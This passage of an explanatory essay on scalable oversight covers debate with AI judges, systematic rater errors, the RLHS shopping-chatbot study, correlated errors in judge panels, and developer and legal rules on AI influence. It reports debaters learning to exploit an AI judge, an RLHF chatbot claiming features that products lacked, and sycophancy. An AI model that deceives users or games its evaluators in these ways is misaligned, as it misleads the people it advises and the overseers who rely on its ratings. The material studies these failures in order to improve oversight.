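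The researchers chose those styles by hand, but training could discover them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found a benefit from training with debate using an AI judge. It also warns that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limiting arguments to 150 words prevented this in its experiments, but such a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

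Debate may not keep up with stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

All the experiments with human judges used questions that have a correct answer. A debate could correct Alice's beliefs about trains and fares, but nobody can look up in a timetable whether her friends matter more to her than £400 a month. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions involving value judgements from their proposal, which concerns an AI system doing research inside an AI company. Debate is therefore better suited to the factual claims behind a decision about someone's welfare than to the decision as a whole.

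### Why systematic errors are harder to handle

Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to cancel out over the course of training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Suppose Alice would be 1 point better off staying in her flat than moving, and each person who compares the two makes a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single comparison is unreliable, but the average of 100 has a standard error of only 0.2 points, so it will almost always favour staying. If everyone also overrates moving by 1.5 points because the saving is easy to see, the average will favour moving by about 0.5 points, however many people take part.

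The earlier calculations about search assumed errors that varied randomly from plan to plan but were fixed for each plan, so asking the same people again would not remove them either.

A system can also learn to produce whatever causes a systematic error. If raters reliably prefer answers that mention savings, training will produce more such answers. A rater who sometimes presses the wrong button doesn't have this effect, because no kind of answer makes a mistake in the system's favour more likely.

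*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, considers how debate could work if people are wrong about a small fraction of questions, ε, and nobody knows which ones. One system tries to establish a claim and a critic tries to refute it. The critic may replace people's answers with its own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the first system could then win only with an argument that would hold up despite errors on that fraction of questions.

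The protection depends on which questions ε refers to. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of a million everyday questions, they are wrong about 10,000, and well-trained debaters might steer most of their disputes towards those. People would then be wrong about most of the questions that decide debates. Developers can observe which questions debates end on, but they would still have to assume that people make few errors on those questions.

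Commenters on the post raised two further difficulties. First, a critic might use its whole allowance on a single case. Questions about one flat are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the critic could overrule every answer relevant to Alice's move and defeat even a sound argument for moving. Second, nobody can measure ε where there are no correct answers to compare with. A reply suggested paying teams of experts to answer some questions more carefully, and also raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. Adjusting ε this way, however, sets the limit by usefulness rather than safety.

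### Asking after the consequences

Some errors arise because people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether collecting the ratings later helps. They trained small language models to advise shoppers who were choosing between three products. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the model could see all the products' features.

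The outcome was worth 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if she bought something unsuitable. If she bought something suitable, it was worth

lowest price of any suitable product / price she paid,

which gives 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

A larger language model played the shoppers during training. With ordinary RLHF, it compared conversations before finding out how the purchases had turned out. With reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first saw a simulated outcome, for example that the television did not have 8K resolution. RLHF made the simulated shoppers more satisfied but lowered the true value of their choices below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

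Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 real people.

| Measure | Trained with RLHF | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, which shows that an immediate rating can reveal little.

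RLHS works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product. The chatbot can still raise a shopper's expectations, but this no longer raises its score if the product then disappoints her. Designers have to keep the conversation out of the information used to simulate the product. Otherwise, the chatbot's false claims about the television could become true in the simulation.

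Liang and colleagues argue that the protection holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort a simulation it can't affect. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but training would still reward the chatbot for recommending things that the simulator overrates. If simulated televisions never broke down, for example, training would favour recommending cheap, unreliable ones.

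Judging a life in hindsight is also much harder than checking a screen's resolution. After a year in the new flat, Alice knows how moving turned out but not how staying would have. She may have got used to seeing fewer people and so want less company. The theory behind RLHS assumes fixed preferences, so it does not cover this possibility or cases like that of Bob the conspiracy theorist. An assistant that talks to Alice throughout the year could also affect what she remembers and what she blames for any unhappiness.

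Before she moves, she could guard against some of this by writing down what would count as failure, such as seeing her sister less than once a month. She could still decide later that the test was mistaken, but she could at least see from the record that her standard had changed.

### When a second opinion is independent

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions about human supervision, asks whether it helps to pool several people's ratings, let them discuss their views or give them more time. Each of these adds a second opinion of some kind, which helps less if the opinions are wrong in the same cases.

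Suppose 11 people vote on whether Alice should move. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. If the recommendation is misleading enough that each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of independent voters is right about 25 per cent of the time, less often than a single voter. A search that selects for the majority's approval would tend to find recommendations that mislead most voters.

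Carro and colleagues found a small benefit from voting. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for individuals in the same pool. Discussing the question did not help. Accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it.

Discussion among judges can fail because those who are right may give way more often than those who are wrong. In an experiment with panels of AI judges, researchers gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave way 26 per cent of the time when they were right and 18 per cent of the time when they were wrong. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in seven-member panels that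 used different models and simulated personalities, but the experiment could not show which of those two differences mattered.

Different AI reviewers can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared data and training methods may make AI systems' outputs more alike than those of different people. It also predicts that optimisation will concentrate a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An AI reviewer that learned from human ratings could miss the same mistakes.

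AI reviewers can be useful where their weaknesses differ from people's. A program does not get tired and can check every claim about trains and rent. It will be less useful for catching flattery if the same raters taught it to prefer flattering answers. AI filtering was only partly effective in the study by Williams and colleagues.

A person can also provide their own second opinion. Alice could record her first reaction to the flat, then work through the reasons for and against, and treat any disagreement between the two as a reason to wait. This applies Wei Dai's suggestion that instinct and reasoning should check each other. However, her reaction and her reasoning are not independent if the assistant supplied both the warm description she reacted to and the facts she is reasoning from. Getting some facts from elsewhere, perhaps by making the journey herself one evening, would help more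 than thinking harder about the assistant's account.

A cooling-off period lets a person reconsider her decision later. EU law, for instance, gives people 14 days to cancel most online purchases. Waiting helps when the error comes from tiredness, excitement or momentary temptation, because these usually pass. It does little about a false belief that she will still hold in two weeks, or about harm that takes years to appear. It also works less well if the assistant keeps reassuring her during that time.

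A check is more informative if training does not reward the system for passing it. Developers could train an assistant on ordinary ratings and keep a panel of careful judges for a final inspection, so that the assistant is never rewarded for persuading the panel. If developers try again after a failed inspection, they still select to some extent for versions that persuade the panel. If each harmful version had a 5 per cent chance of passing and developers inspected 20 of them independently, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

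### Rules about influence

Developers can also tell a system directly which kinds of influence to avoid. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI sets out the intended behaviour of its models in its Model Spec. The table compares the constitution with the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
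|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Claude should not flatter people or be sycophantic. | The assistant should help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing. |
| Dependence | Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. | The assistant should support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. |
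| Manipulation | Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. | The assistant should not use manipulation or hide relevant facts to steer users towards an agenda of its own. |
| Long-term interests | Claude should consider people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. | The assistant should point out conflicts between a user's immediate course and longer-term interests, then respect the user's decision. |

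Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree, but they judge dependence by different standards. Anthropic's standard is whether the person would endorse the dependence on reflection, which the assistant has to predict. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, since a reader can often tell from a transcript whether the assistant discouraged someone from seeing friends. But it is also more likely to be wrong for someone who has good reasons to avoid the people around her.

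Instructions can change how a model behaves, as when Conlon and Schwardmann told a chatbot to be more sycophantic. But a written rule can fail if training rewards something else. OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic in February 2025, two months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from December 2025, before Anthropic published its constitution, so their study provides no evidence about the constitution's effect.

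Developers also have to score how well a model follows the rules, and evaluators can make mistakes. An evaluator looking for flattery might catch open praise but miss an assistant that agrees with Alice by leaving out the strongest objection to her plan.

The law imposes a narrower limit. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits anyone from placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all of the following are true:

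- The system uses subliminal techniques that a person is not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

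Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

A company can break either rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. This matters for systems that learn to exploit people without any hostile aim. However, the word "purposefully" in the first rule leaves room for dispute about whether that rule covers a deceptive technique that a system learned in training and nobody intended.

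Alice's nightly reassurance would be a difficult case. Someone would have to show that the assistant used a prohibited technique, that this appreciably impaired her ability to decide, and that she would have eaten differently without it. They would also have to link the takeaways to significant harm, which might take years to appear and have several causes. The second rule does not list liking reassurance as a vulnerability. The prohibition is better suited to blatant cases, such as an app that deceives people with dementia into giving away their savings.

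Critics can also object that rules about a person's long-term interests impose the developers' idea of a good life. Anthropic or OpenAI might think that Alice should rely less on an assistant and more on her friends, but she might have considered this and still prefer the assistant. A company that overrules her could be as wrong as the system in the earlier example that wrongly inferred present bias, and it would repeat the mistake with everyone like her.

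The objection is weaker against rules about how an assistant may influence people. A rule that it must encourage Alice to see her friends requires a view about how much she should value them, whereas a rule against lying to her about the last train does not. Developers could therefore enforce honesty strictly and offer their ideas about a good life only as advice that she can ignore. Alice might still move to the cheaper flat and regret it, even if she understood exactly what she would lose.
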